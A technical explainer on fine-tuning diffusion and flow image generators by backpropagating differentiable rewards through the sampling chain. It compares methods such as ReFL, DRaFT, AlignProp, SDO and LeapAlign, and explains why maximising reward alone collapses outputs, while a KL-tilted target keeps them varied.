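# Why backpropagating rewards through diffusion and flow sampling finds high-reward modes instead of the target distribution

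## Diffusion and flow models, rewards, and the distribution that fine-tuning is meant to reach

Diffusion and flow models are neural networks that generate images, video, molecular structures and other continuous data by turning random noise into a sample over many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image generators, is a well-known example. A pretrained model imitates its training data, including its flaws, but developers often want something narrower, such as more attractive pictures or a closer match to the prompt. They can fine-tune the model using a reward, a function that scores each sample. If the reward is differentiable, they can backpropagate through the generation steps to find how a sample's score depends on the network's weights, and then adjust the weights to raise the score.

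This procedure, direct reward backpropagation, raises the score quickly, but the model's outputs for a given prompt tend to become very similar and lose the character of the pretrained model's outputs. To judge how far this is a failure, we need to know what fine-tuning should produce. The standard answer in the literature is a specific probability distribution that combines the pretrained model with the reward.

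### From noise to a finished sample

Training begins with corruption. Take a real image x_1 and a draw of pure Gaussian noise x_0, and blend them:

x_t = α_t x_1 + β_t x_0

Time t runs from 0, where the blend is all noise, to 1, where it is all image. Much of the diffusion literature uses the opposite convention, so its formulas must be converted before comparison. The simplest schedule is α_t = t and β_t = 1 − t, a straight line from noise to image. A diffusion model receives the blend, the time and usually a text prompt, and learns to predict the noise in the blend. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image. Many different images could have produced a very noisy blend, so when t is small the best estimate is a blurry average of them, and it sharpens as t grows.

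Generation starts from fresh noise. At each step the network estimates the clean image and the noise, and the sampler recombines the two estimates at a slightly lower noise level. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as coarse-to-fine refinement, with structure and detail becoming more coherent as the noise decreases. The whole sequence of steps is called the sampling chain, and it is typically 40 or 50 steps long in fine-tuning experiments.

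A flow model works from the same blends, but its network predicts a velocity: the direction and speed at which x_t should move. On the straight-line schedule the velocity for one pair is simply x_1 − x_0, and the network learns the average of that quantity over all pairs that pass through the same point. As *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) sets out, the aim is a velocity field v(x, t) whose flow carries the noise distribution at t = 0 to the data distribution at t = 1. Sampling then means following the field in steps of length h:

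x_{t+h} = x_t + h v(x_t, t)

The score connects diffusion and flow models. It is the gradient of the log density, s(x, t) = ∇ log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of blends at time t, and it points from x towards places where blends are more common. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean m and variance 1, the score is m − x, which points towards the mean and grows in size with distance from it. The average noise in a blend equals −β_t s(x, t), so a network that predicts noise also gives the score, up to a known factor. The velocity can be computed from the score too, and on the straight-line schedule it is v = (x + (1 − t)s)/t. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) uses these identities to treat diffusion and flow models as one family, which is why results about fine-tuning one often carry over to the other.

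### Deterministic and stochastic samplers

Following the velocity field is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the finished image. In the limit of small steps, it solves the ordinary differential equation (ODE) dx = v dt. The standard deterministic sampler for diffusion models is denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM) in its usual noiseless form.

One can also inject fresh noise along the way, which gives a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

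dx = [v(x, t) + (σ_t²/2) s(x, t)] dt + σ_t dB

Here dB is a small random noise term and σ_t sets its size. The noise spreads the samples out, and the added score term pulls them back towards dense regions just fast enough to cancel the spreading. The samples therefore have the same distribution at every time t as they do under the ODE, whatever σ_t is. The older sampler DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) corresponds to one choice of σ_t, and *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) shows that the same trained network works for both deterministic and noisy sampling.

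That equality assumes a perfect network and very small steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues sampled their pretrained flow model with 40 steps and measured an average ClipScore (an automatic rating of how well an image matches its prompt) of 28.32 with the ODE and 24.15 with the noisy sampler.

The samplers also differ in how much a finished sample depends on its starting noise. The starting noise fully determines the sample under the ODE, but the two are independent at the noise level that matches DDPM. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a noise schedule memoryless. For the straight-line path, the memoryless schedule is σ_t² = 2(1 − t)/t, which is infinite at t = 0 and falls to zero at t = 1. The choice of sampler is mostly a practical one for plain generation, but it matters when training includes a KL penalty.

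### Rewards that stand in for human judgement

Most rewards in this field are themselves neural networks. A reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like it. Many build on CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared feature space, and fine-tune it on curated preference data, as Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) note in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Four names recur:

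- LAION Aesthetic rates how attractive an image looks, without regard to the prompt.
- PickScore learned from people's choices between images made for the same prompt.
- HPSv2, the second Human Preference Score, learned from a larger collection of such choices.
- ImageReward learned from human rankings and scores an image against its prompt.

These rewards have very different scales. In *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report that images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 average 5.83 on LAION Aesthetic and about 0.24 on HPSv2. A half-point gain is therefore modest on LAION Aesthetic but very large on HPSv2.

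Because these reward models are differentiable, they supply a gradient ∇r(x) as well as a score. The gradient gives the direction of change, across all pixels at once, that raises the score fastest. Policy-gradient methods learn from the score values alone, which takes many more samples. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that reward models, like other neural networks, have adversarial examples. These are inputs with odd artefacts that score well for no reason a person would accept, and a procedure that follows the gradient can find them. Raising the measured reward past the point where real quality stops improving is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

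Fine-tuning rarely changes all of the generator's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and adds to selected weight matrices a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 8, which Liu and colleagues use, training adjusts 16,000 numbers for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix instead of a million. This saves memory, which matters when gradients have to pass through a long sampling chain. It also restricts how the model can change, but doesn't directly limit how far its outputs move.

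### The target distribution

Call the pretrained generator the base model and its output distribution p_base. Fine-tuning should raise the reward without throwing away what p_base contains, so the objective needs a measure of departure. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ p_base) = E_p[log(p(x)/p_base(x))]

where E_p is the average over samples from p. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is lopsided. A new distribution that produces things the base model never produces has infinite divergence, while one that stops producing half of the base model's range, and keeps the other half in proportion, has a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69. Subtracting this penalty from the expected reward gives the standard objective:

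J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − λ KL(p ‖ p_base)

The temperature λ is the weight on staying close to the base model. One distribution maximises J:

p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the target distribution, or tilted distribution. The proof takes two lines. Putting both terms of J under one average gives J(p) = λ E_p[log(p_base(x) exp(r(x)/λ)/p(x))], and substituting the definition of p* turns that into

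J(p) = λ log Z − λ KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when p = p*. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives this argument for λ = 1.

Papers use different symbols for the temperature, which this report writes as λ. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses β. In Adjoint Matching, λ multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the temperature. Liu and colleagues also use β for the inverse temperature.

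Suppose a base model makes two types of image equally often, with rewards of 1 and 1.5. At λ = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.5 × e¹ ≈ 1.36 and 0.5 × e^1.5 ≈ 2.24, so the target shares are 37.8% and 62.2%. Maximising reward alone gives 0% and 100%, because every sample of the lesser type lowers the average. Other temperatures fall in between:

| λ | Share, reward 1 | Share, reward 1.5 | Expected reward | KL from base | Chance that two samples differ in type |
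|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base model) | 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 1.31 | 0.03 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 1.37 | 0.11 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1.50 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Reward alone | 0% | 100% | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0% |

At λ = 1, the target distribution has J = 1.28, the base model 1.25, and the fully collapsed model 0.81, so by this measure collapse is worse than no fine-tuning. At λ = 0.1, the target itself is nearly collapsed. Whether a loss of variety after fine-tuning is a flaw therefore depends on the temperature.

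Real experiments can use very low temperatures. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues multiply the ImageReward score by between 1,000 and 12,500, so λ is between 0.001 and 0.00008. If the ImageReward scores of the two types above differed by 0.5, the target odds would be e^500 to 1 even at the highest of these temperatures. Images with equal rewards keep their base-model odds relative to each other at any λ, so even a very low-temperature target can be varied if many different images score equally well. A training run of ordinary length may not get close to so sharp a target.

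Some researchers doubt that the tilted distribution is the right goal. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, observe that tilting moves probability between types of image that the reward was not meant to rank. Their example has two equally common clusters of points, one tight and one wide, both centred on a line, with a reward for lying near that line. Tilting is meant to squeeze each cluster towards the line, but it also increases the tight cluster's share of the probability, because more of that cluster's points already lie near the line. With variances of 1 and 4 and λ = 1, their formula gives the tight cluster 61% of the target p*, however far apart the clusters are, so even a method that reached p* exactly would produce this imbalance.

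### How papers measure diversity and prior fidelity

Researchers can't determine a large image model's density from its samples, so they compare image features instead. To measure diversity, most use DreamSim, a perceptual distance trained to agree with human judgements of visual similarity. They generate a batch of images for one prompt, average the distance between all pairs, and then average over prompts. Identical images score zero. Passaro and colleagues use the cosine distance between feature vectors, while Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use the squared distance, which is twice as large for vectors of length one. Scores can therefore be compared safely only within a paper.

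A model that produced varied but poor images would score well on DreamSim diversity, so this metric is usually reported with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). FID measures the distance between two sets of images using the mean and covariance of each set's features. It most often compares generated images with real ones. When used to measure prior fidelity, meaning how well the fine-tuned model keeps the content and look of the base model's outputs, it compares the fine-tuned model's images with the base model's, and a lower FID is better.

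Liu and colleagues compute this FID for each prompt separately and average the results. On their animal prompts the base model scores 216 against its own images, presumably because small batches from the same model differ by chance, so other scores should be judged by how far they rise above 216. FID also penalizes every departure from the base model, including the improvement the reward was supposed to bring, a weakness that Jena and colleagues point out in measures of this kind. Even a perfect sampler of p* would therefore score worse than the base model.

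## Training runs that backpropagate a reward through sampling

The first researchers to fine-tune image generators with reward gradients mostly ignored the target distribution, dropping the KL term from the objective and maximising the expected reward E[r(x)] alone. Three algorithms from 2023, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, set the pattern for later work and differ mainly in how far back through the sampling chain they send the gradient. Their training runs produced two observations that are easy to confuse: gradients through long chains are unstable, and the outputs of the fine-tuned models become more alike.

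### The gradient of a finished sample

Write z_0 for the starting noise and z_N for the finished sample of an N-step chain (the papers below count in the other direction). Leaving out the time and the prompt, each step is

z_{n+1} = z_n + h v_θ(z_n)

where θ stands for the trainable weights. The same weights act at every step, so a small change to them alters the result of every step. The chain rule adds up those effects:

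∇_θ r(z_N) = h Σ_{n=0}^{N−1} (∂v_θ(z_n)/∂θ)ᵀ J_{n+1}ᵀ ⋯ J_{N−1}ᵀ ∇r(z_N)

J_m = I + h ∂v_θ(z_m)/∂z_m

The sum is easiest to read from right to left, starting with ∇r, the reward model's gradient at the finished image. Each Jacobian J_m is a matrix describing how a small change in the state entering step m changes the state leaving it, and multiplying by it carries the gradient back one step. At step n, the factor ∂v_θ/∂θ turns the result into a change in the weights. The number of these Jacobians in a step's contribution grows from zero for the last step to N − 1 for the first, which is 49 in a 50-step chain.

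Multiplying many Jacobians together can make the gradient explode or vanish. If each one stretched the gradient by 10%, the first step's contribution would end up 107 times too large, while a 10% shrinkage at each one would reduce it to 1/175 of its size.

Backpropagating through sampling also takes a lot of memory, because differentiating each step requires the activations (the intermediate values inside the network) from when that step ran. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion uses about 20 GB for one image, so differentiating a 50-step chain would use about 1 TB. LoRA reduced the trainable weights from 800 million to 800,000 and halved the memory to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing then reduced it to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU.

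Checkpointing uses less memory but more computation. The sampler stores only the state entering each step and discards the activations. During the backward pass, it runs the network again at each step to rebuild that step's activations, then discards them after use. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that their method only doubles the computation in a training step. Checkpointing yields exactly the same gradient as storing every activation, so it does not limit the growth of Jacobian products. Training also still has to run the sampler. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) puts the computation for a training iteration that unrolls 50 steps at around 50 times that of ordinary flow-matching training.

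### ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp

*ImageReward* (2023), the paper behind the reward model of that name, introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL), which avoids the long chain altogether. One training iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise, and pick a random step near the end of the chain.
2. Run the sampler up to that step without recording gradients.
3. Call the network once more, with gradients on, and jump straight to an estimate of the finished image. In the notation of the previous section, with t running from noise at 0 to image at 1, the estimate is x̂ = x_t + (1 − t) v_θ(x_t, t).
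4. Score x̂ with the reward model and backpropagate through that single network call.

The chosen step has to be late because a reward model can't reliably score the blurry estimates from early steps. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ReFL's full objective also includes the ordinary pretraining loss and sets negative rewards to zero. ReFL's inventors reported that choosing the step at random made training more stable than always using the last one.

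ReFL scores an estimate of the finished sample, and that estimate has errors. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) scores the finished sample itself. Its basic method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), uses every term of the gradient above, with LoRA and checkpointing to reduce memory use. A variant, DRaFT-K, keeps only the terms for the last K steps by applying a stop-gradient operation to the state when K steps remain. With K = 1, the gradient has no Jacobians between steps, and checkpointing is unnecessary.

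A one-step gradient from a single image is noisy, and each new image takes 50 network calls to generate. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") therefore computes extra gradients from each image. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image at the level of the last step, removes it with one network call, scores the result and adds that gradient to the total. With two re-noised copies per image, Clark and colleagues found DRaFT-LV about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, with about 10% more computation.

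AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, also scores the finished sample but varies the number of steps it backpropagates through, drawing K uniformly between 0 and 50. They argue that a fixed cut-off biases training towards short-range effects and that a random one reduces this bias. This is only partly right for the gradient they write, because dropping terms at random leaves the average unbiased only if the remaining terms are scaled up to compensate, and their formula has no such scaling. The last sampling step contributes almost every time and the first only about one time in 50, so AlignProp still trains mostly on late steps.

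### What happened in the 2023 runs

Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried full backpropagation on Stable Diffusion, but within two epochs the model generated the same image for every prompt. They then truncated backpropagation at random, and chose the range 0 to 50 because it did best in their human evaluations.

Clark and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a 50-step deterministic sampler. Their smallest experiment used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and LAION Aesthetic as the reward. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method that needed 50,000 reward evaluations to reach 7.4. The images improved at first, but later in training they collapsed into very similar high-reward images.

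Some of the gains from reward gradients were real. Clark and colleagues also trained a larger model on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and LAION Aesthetic rewards. It almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the base model did so less than half the time. But the trained model sometimes produced elaborate images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, so it had lost some of the base model's range.

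Cruder rewards failed more visibly. When the team rewarded images for being hard to compress as JPEGs, long training filled the images with high-frequency texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms. When the reward was plain CLIP similarity, the score kept improving while image quality got worse.

Scoring a model with a reward it was not trained on gives a rough idea of how specific its gains are. Training with DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 raised the mean HPSv2 score by 0.077, while training on PickScore raised it by only 0.018, although both rewards are meant to predict the same human preferences. Real disagreement between the two groups of raters may explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

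### How far back the gradient should go

The clearest test of depth comes from Clark and colleagues' larger runs, which trained for 10,000 steps on HPSv2 and measured the mean score on four categories of held-out prompts. I.e. every row below except the first comes from the same base model, reward and number of updates:

| Method | Steps that carry gradient | Mean HPSv2 | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|
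| Base model | None | 0.2695 | 0 |
| DRaFT (full chain) | 50 | 0.3033 | 0.0338 |
| DRaFT-30 | Last 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 |
| DRaFT-10 | Last 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 |
| DRaFT-5 | Last 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 |
| DRaFT-1 | Last 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 |
| ReFL | One random late step | 0.3427 | 0.0732 |
| DRaFT-LV | Last 1, with re-noising | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |

Full backpropagation achieved well under half the gain of DRaFT-5 and used far more computation per update. The shallow methods differed much less from one another. In training on LAION Aesthetic, performance also fell as K rose above 10.

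Exploding gradients are the likely reason. Clark and colleagues found that gradient norms grew steeply with K. They then tested gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, with limits from 0.001 to 1,000. For the full chain, the tightest limit helped substantially and the loosest hindered training. The limit made almost no difference for DRaFT-1, as one would expect if the Jacobian products cause the exploding gradients.

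Clipping did not close the gap, perhaps because it shortens a gradient without changing its direction. Beyond K = 30, the measured gradient was nearly orthogonal to the DRaFT-1 gradient, because the contributions from earlier steps had swamped the last step's contribution. The poor reward at K = 50 suggests that much of this gradient was noise, although orthogonality alone doesn't show that, since early steps may simply call for different changes to the weights.

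Gradients can explode even over a short sampling chain. *SAC Flow* (2025) trained flow models to choose actions in reinforcement learning, and in its unmodified baseline the gradient norm grew sharply over four sampling steps. A redesigned velocity network kept the norm steady. The number of steps therefore matters less than how the Jacobian at each step changes the gradient.

Unlike DRaFT's depth test, AlignProp's favours deeper gradients over K = 1. After 100 epochs on HPSv2, Prabhudesai and colleagues report average rewards equivalent to 0.291 for K = 1, 0.314 for K = 10 and 0.330 for random K. The two teams used different versions of Stable Diffusion, different prompts and different amounts of training, and a shallow gradient may need more updates to reach the same reward. In DRaFT's longer runs, K = 1 reached 0.347, above the best AlignProp figure, though the scores come from different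 test prompts. On this evidence, very deep gradients are a poor choice, but the best shallow depth depends on the set-up.

The last of 50 steps can only touch up an almost finished image, but training only that step works because the same network serves every step, so a change learned at the end acts from the beginning. Clark and colleagues tested this explanation by switching the LoRA weights on partway through sampling. When they used the adapted weights only for the last few steps, the images barely changed. Substantial changes needed the adapted weights for at least 10 to 20 steps. When they instead used the adapted weights at the start and switched them off later, they found that the early steps were important too.

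Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, found the same with ReFL. Their model trained only on steps from the last quarter of a 40-step chain, but it had to run at least 30 of the 40 steps to produce its high-quality images. They suggest that because the fine-tuned network generates the whole chain during training, it can start raising the reward in the early steps, so the final steps need to raise it less. Since the early steps fix composition, pose and background, training can make these features less diverse even if the gradient never reaches those steps.

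The early steps seem to change more in some models than in others. In *LeapAlign*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a much larger flow model, for 300 iterations. They found that ReFL and DRaFT-LV left its layouts similar to the base model's. The short training may partly explain this similarity.

### How backpropagation is done now

Hardly anyone now chooses between backpropagating through the full sampling chain and backpropagating through only its last few steps, the two options in the 2023 results. In DRaFT, the gradient can reach an early step only by passing through dozens of Jacobians. In newer methods, it reaches early steps by passing through one Jacobian or none.

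DRTune, from 2024, was an early example. It stops the gradient at the network's input, so a step's velocity still depends on the weights but no longer on the state that entered it. In the formula above this replaces every J_m with the identity matrix, and the gradient becomes a plain sum:

g = h Σ (∂v_θ(z_n)/∂θ)ᵀ ∇r

DRTune takes this sum over a few steps spread through the chain.

*You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same gradient from parallel sampling. A finished sample equals the starting noise plus all the velocity steps, z_N = z_0 + h Σ v_θ(z_n). A parallel sampler can use Picard iteration, which guesses every state in the chain at once, puts the guesses into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeats until they stop changing. Differentiating only the final round treats the states on the right as constants, so the gradient is a plain sum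 over steps. The paper's method, Shortcut Diffusion Optimization (SDO), estimates this sum from one random step per update. In code, the sampler runs normally, with gradients switched on only for that step's network call.

Dou and colleagues prove that the shortcut differs from the exact gradient by at most cρL/(1 − c), where c < 1 is the factor by which each Picard round shrinks differences between guesses, ρ is an upper bound on the size of the reward gradient, and L is an upper bound on a round's sensitivity to the weights. This bound is 11% of ρL when c = 0.1 and nine times ρL when c = 0.9. They argue that c is small because parallel samplers converge in a few rounds.

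That argument is hard to reconcile with their own measurements. The same assumptions limit the exact gradient's norm to ρL/(1 − c), so the norm could grow little if c were small, yet in their experiments it rose sharply with depth. SDO is probably better thought of as a steadier substitute for the exact gradient than as a close approximation to it.

SDO works well as a substitute. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on paintings of 45 animals, with LAION Aesthetic and HPSv2 as rewards. SDO's gradient norm stayed level at every depth, and it converged faster than AlignProp in about half the running time. In their runs, backpropagating through only the last step eventually became unstable, another sign that DRaFT-1's success doesn't carry over to every set-up.

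Liang and colleagues found some value in keeping a single Jacobian. Their method, LeapAlign, first runs the full sampler without gradients and picks two random times in the chain. It then connects the earlier time to the later one, and the later one to the finished image, with one long straight step each. The reward model still scores the real finished image, and only the gradient follows the shortened path. That gradient has a direct term for each step and a nested term that passes through one Jacobian.

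At full strength, the nested term inflated the gradient and hurt training, so LeapAlign multiplies it by 0.3. LeapAlign's final score on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, was 0.4092, compared with 0.4064 without the nested term. DRTune scored 0.3882, so most of LeapAlign's advantage over it came from other parts of the design.

Early steps matter more when the task concerns layout. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.654, DRTune 0.710 and LeapAlign 0.742. Restricting LeapAlign to the second half of the sampling chain lowered its score.

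Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, place these methods in one framework. The sampler runs once without gradients and stores its states and velocities. A second, sparser computation then repeats only selected network calls with gradients on. The designer chooses those calls, their weights, what the reward model sees, and whether any gradient crosses between steps. The main methods compare as follows:

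| Method | What the reward model scores | Steps that receive a gradient | Most Jacobians crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL (2023) | One-step estimate | One random late step | 0 |
| DRaFT (2023) | Finished sample | All N | N − 1 |
| DRaFT-K (2023) | Finished sample | Last K | K − 1 |
| DRaFT-LV (2023) | Finished sample and re-noised copies | Last one | 0 |
| AlignProp (2023) | Finished sample | Last K, with K random | Up to N − 1 |
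| DRTune (2024) | One-step estimate from a late step | A few, spread out | 0 |
| SDO (2025) | Finished sample | One at random | 0 |
| LeapAlign (2026) | Finished sample | Two at random | 1, scaled down |
| FlowBP-Sparse (2026) | Finished sample | Several at random | 0 |
| FlowBP-Bridge (2026) | Finished sample | Several, in two groups | 1, scaled down |

Wang and colleagues, who call their own variants FlowBP, also tested whether the reward model should score the finished sample or an estimate of it. On FLUX.1-dev, scoring the finished sample raised ReFL's HPSv2.1 score from 0.3930 to 0.3993 and DRTune's from 0.3920 to 0.4004. Four other measures of preference, quality and prompt-following also improved.

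The refinements in the table improve only modestly on plain ReFL. Across the three flow models that Wang and colleagues tested, plain ReFL achieved between 82% and 92% of the largest HPSv2.1 gain by any method. The people proposing the new methods also implemented the baselines, so the true gaps could be smaller. Single-step methods remain in use for large models. *CRAFT* (2026) uses single-step ReFL to fine-tune a large diffusion transformer to depict particular subjects, and cites the method's low memory use and stability.

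### Stable gradients do not keep the images varied

Exploding gradients make it harder to raise the reward. In Clark and colleagues' depth test, backpropagating through the full chain produced the largest gradients and the lowest final reward of any fine-tuned model. Loss of diversity is a different problem, which appears when training succeeds in raising the reward. Truncation and shortcuts help with exploding gradients, but models trained with them still lose diversity.

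Sorokin and colleagues tracked a ReFL run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Each update backpropagated through a single late step, so no Jacobian product could explode. The reward rose steadily while diversity fell on three measures, including the average distance between features of images made for the same prompt. The model began to draw similar faces and put the same spots of light in the background. Clark and colleagues also saw reduced diversity and photorealism in unselected samples from DRaFT-1, the most heavily truncated version of their method. They tried several countermeasures, including smaller LoRA weights, early stopping, a KL penalty, dropout in the reward model and a bonus for varied images.

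SDO is perhaps the clearest case, because Dou and colleagues measured the gradient norm and found it stable, yet their fine-tuned models still lost diversity. The loss was most noticeable with the LAION Aesthetic reward, where the model converged on highly specific, high-reward images.

The cause of AlignProp's two-epoch collapse is less clear. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to over-optimisation, and they may be right, because a reward like LAION Aesthetic ignores the prompt and so doesn't discourage the model from producing the same image for every prompt. But a few very large updates could also damage a network until it ignored its prompt, whatever the reward. Clark and colleagues clipped their gradients in every experiment, and their full-chain run did not over-optimise rapidly, reaching only a modest reward after 10,000 steps. AlignProp's collapse is the most dramatic in this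 literature, but it is weaker evidence about diversity than the slower collapses under stable gradients.

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) warns that reward gradients are efficient but carry a higher risk of reward hacking, and Liang and colleagues saw signs of it in LeapAlign. Their training loss stops optimizing an image's reward once it passes a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 slightly lowered the final HPSv2.1 score and cut the ImageReward score, which training did not use, from 1.51 to 1.39.

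The main comparisons by Liang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues don't include a diversity score. Liang and colleagues generated four images for each of 400 prompts and averaged the rewards, so four near-copies can score as well as four different images.

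## What the mathematics says about maximising reward alone

When the only objective is to maximise expected reward, the optimal model generates only the highest-reward image for each prompt, or a few images if they tie, however accurate the reward is. This result describes only the end point of training. Predicting what an unfinished run produces also requires tracking how the samples move during training.

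### The point-mass lemma

Let M be the highest reward that any sample can have. For any distribution p,

M − E_p[r(x)] = ∫ p(x) (M − r(x)) dx

Neither factor under the integral is negative, so the gap is zero only if p puts no probability on samples with r(x) < M. If exactly one sample x* has reward M, the only optimal distribution is a point mass at x*, which means the model produces x* every time. Jena and colleagues prove this as a lemma and call it the inevitability of reward hacking. If several samples tie for the maximum, every mixture of them is optimal, including one that uses only a single sample, so maximising expected reward never requires variety.

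This happens because the expected reward E_p[r(x)] is linear in p. A mixture of two distributions has the weighted average of their average rewards, so putting any probability on samples worse than the best one keeps the average below the maximum. The KL penalty is not linear in p, which allows the full objective to have its maximum at a spread-out distribution.

For a text-to-image model, the lemma applies to each prompt separately. HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so its highest-scoring image for "cat" should differ from its highest-scoring image for "dog". LAION Aesthetic ignores the prompt, so a model can maximise it by producing the same highest-scoring image for every prompt.

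Making the reward model noisier does not prevent collapse. Clark and colleagues applied dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to the aesthetic reward model, and the images still collapsed at a dropout rate of 0.95. Jena and colleagues explain that averaging over this randomness gives another reward function, which has its own maximum.

### What the lemma leaves out

The lemma allows p to be any distribution at all, whereas a real network can represent only some of them. That turns out to be little protection, because a point mass is one of the easiest distributions for a flow model to represent. On the straight-line schedule, the velocity field

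v(x, t) = (c − x)/(1 − t)

carries every starting point to the same image c. At the last step of length h, the sampler computes x + h(c − x)/h, which is exactly c. This is also the field that a flow model would learn from a dataset containing one image.

LoRA narrows the set of reachable distributions further, but Jena and colleagues still found severe collapse when using it. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL with PickScore as the reward and prompted it for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The base model varied the pose and background across six images, and the fine-tuned model lost that variation.

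The lemma also gives no convergence rate, which is a more serious omission. Nobody trains to the optimum, so a run that stops early might in principle pass close to the target distribution on its way to the point mass, depending on the path it takes.

### How samples move during training

Write a finished sample as x = G_θ(z), where z is all the noise that the sampler uses. Suppose for now that the network is so flexible that it can move each sample independently of the others. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then moves every sample straight uphill:

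dx/dτ = ∇r(x)

Here τ is training time, whereas t is time within the sampling chain. The base model does not appear in this equation, so it only determines where the samples start. The other samples do not appear either, so nothing keeps two samples from ending up in the same place.

The movement that would lead to the target distribution has two more terms. They come from splitting the KL penalty in two, an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma:

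−λ KL(p ‖ p_base) = λ E_p[log p_base(x)] + λ H(p)

where H(p) = −E_p[log p(x)] is the entropy of p, a measure of its spread. Now change p by a small amount δp. To first order, the full objective J changes by

∫ [r(x) + λ log p_base(x) − λ log p(x) − λ] δp(x) dx

The final −λ has no effect, because probabilities must still sum to one and so δp integrates to zero. To raise J fastest, each sample should move along the gradient of what remains in the bracket:

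dx/dτ = ∇r(x) + λ ∇log p_base(x) − λ ∇log p(x)

This is a Wasserstein gradient flow, which performs gradient ascent on a whole distribution by moving its samples. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows and Forward-Only Diffusion Are Not Enough for Multimodal Sampling* (2026) derives the corresponding velocity for a KL divergence in the same way.

The second term is the base model's score, which pulls samples towards images that the base model often makes. The third is minus the score of the current output distribution, and it pushes samples away from crowded regions. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) calls these effects attraction and repulsion. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) shows that the repulsive term alone gives exactly the heat equation, so it would spread samples out the way heat spreads through a solid.

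Since ∇log p* = ∇r/λ + ∇log p_base, the three terms add up to λ(∇log p* − ∇log p). This sum is zero everywhere only if p = p*, so with all three terms the samples stop moving only at the target distribution. *Gradient Flow Drifting* (2026) proves this result for a wider family of divergences.

Adding the base score without the repulsive term only changes the reward being maximised, to r(x) + λ log p_base(x). The lemma still applies, so the optimum is a point mass at the highest peak of the target distribution rather than the distribution itself.

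A similar problem occurs in text-to-3D generation. Score distillation adjusts a 3D object until its images from every angle are likely under a pretrained image model. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2024) shows that the entropy term drops out of the training objective, so each view collapses to the most likely image. Restoring the term requires the score of the current outputs, which has no known formula. *Repulsive Latent Score Distillation for Solving Inverse Problems* (2024) describes one solution, which is to fine-tune a second diffusion model to estimate that score throughout training.

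The base score alone does not keep samples faithful to the prior either, because the highest-density point of a distribution can be very different from a typical sample. A standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie about 100 units away. Similarly, an image at the peak of p* could look unlike anything the base model normally generates.

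Omitting the base score instead, while keeping the repulsive term, leads to a distribution proportional to exp(r(x)/λ). This distribution has spread but does not depend on the base model. Liu and colleagues warned that a model trained towards the reward alone might lose what it had learned about natural images, so they added the base density to their target.

### A worked example

All of this can be solved exactly in one dimension. Let the base distribution be N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let the reward be r(x) = −(x − 2)²/2, and set λ = 1. The target is then

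p*(x) ∝ exp(−x²/2 − (x − 2)²/2) ∝ exp(−(x − 1)²)

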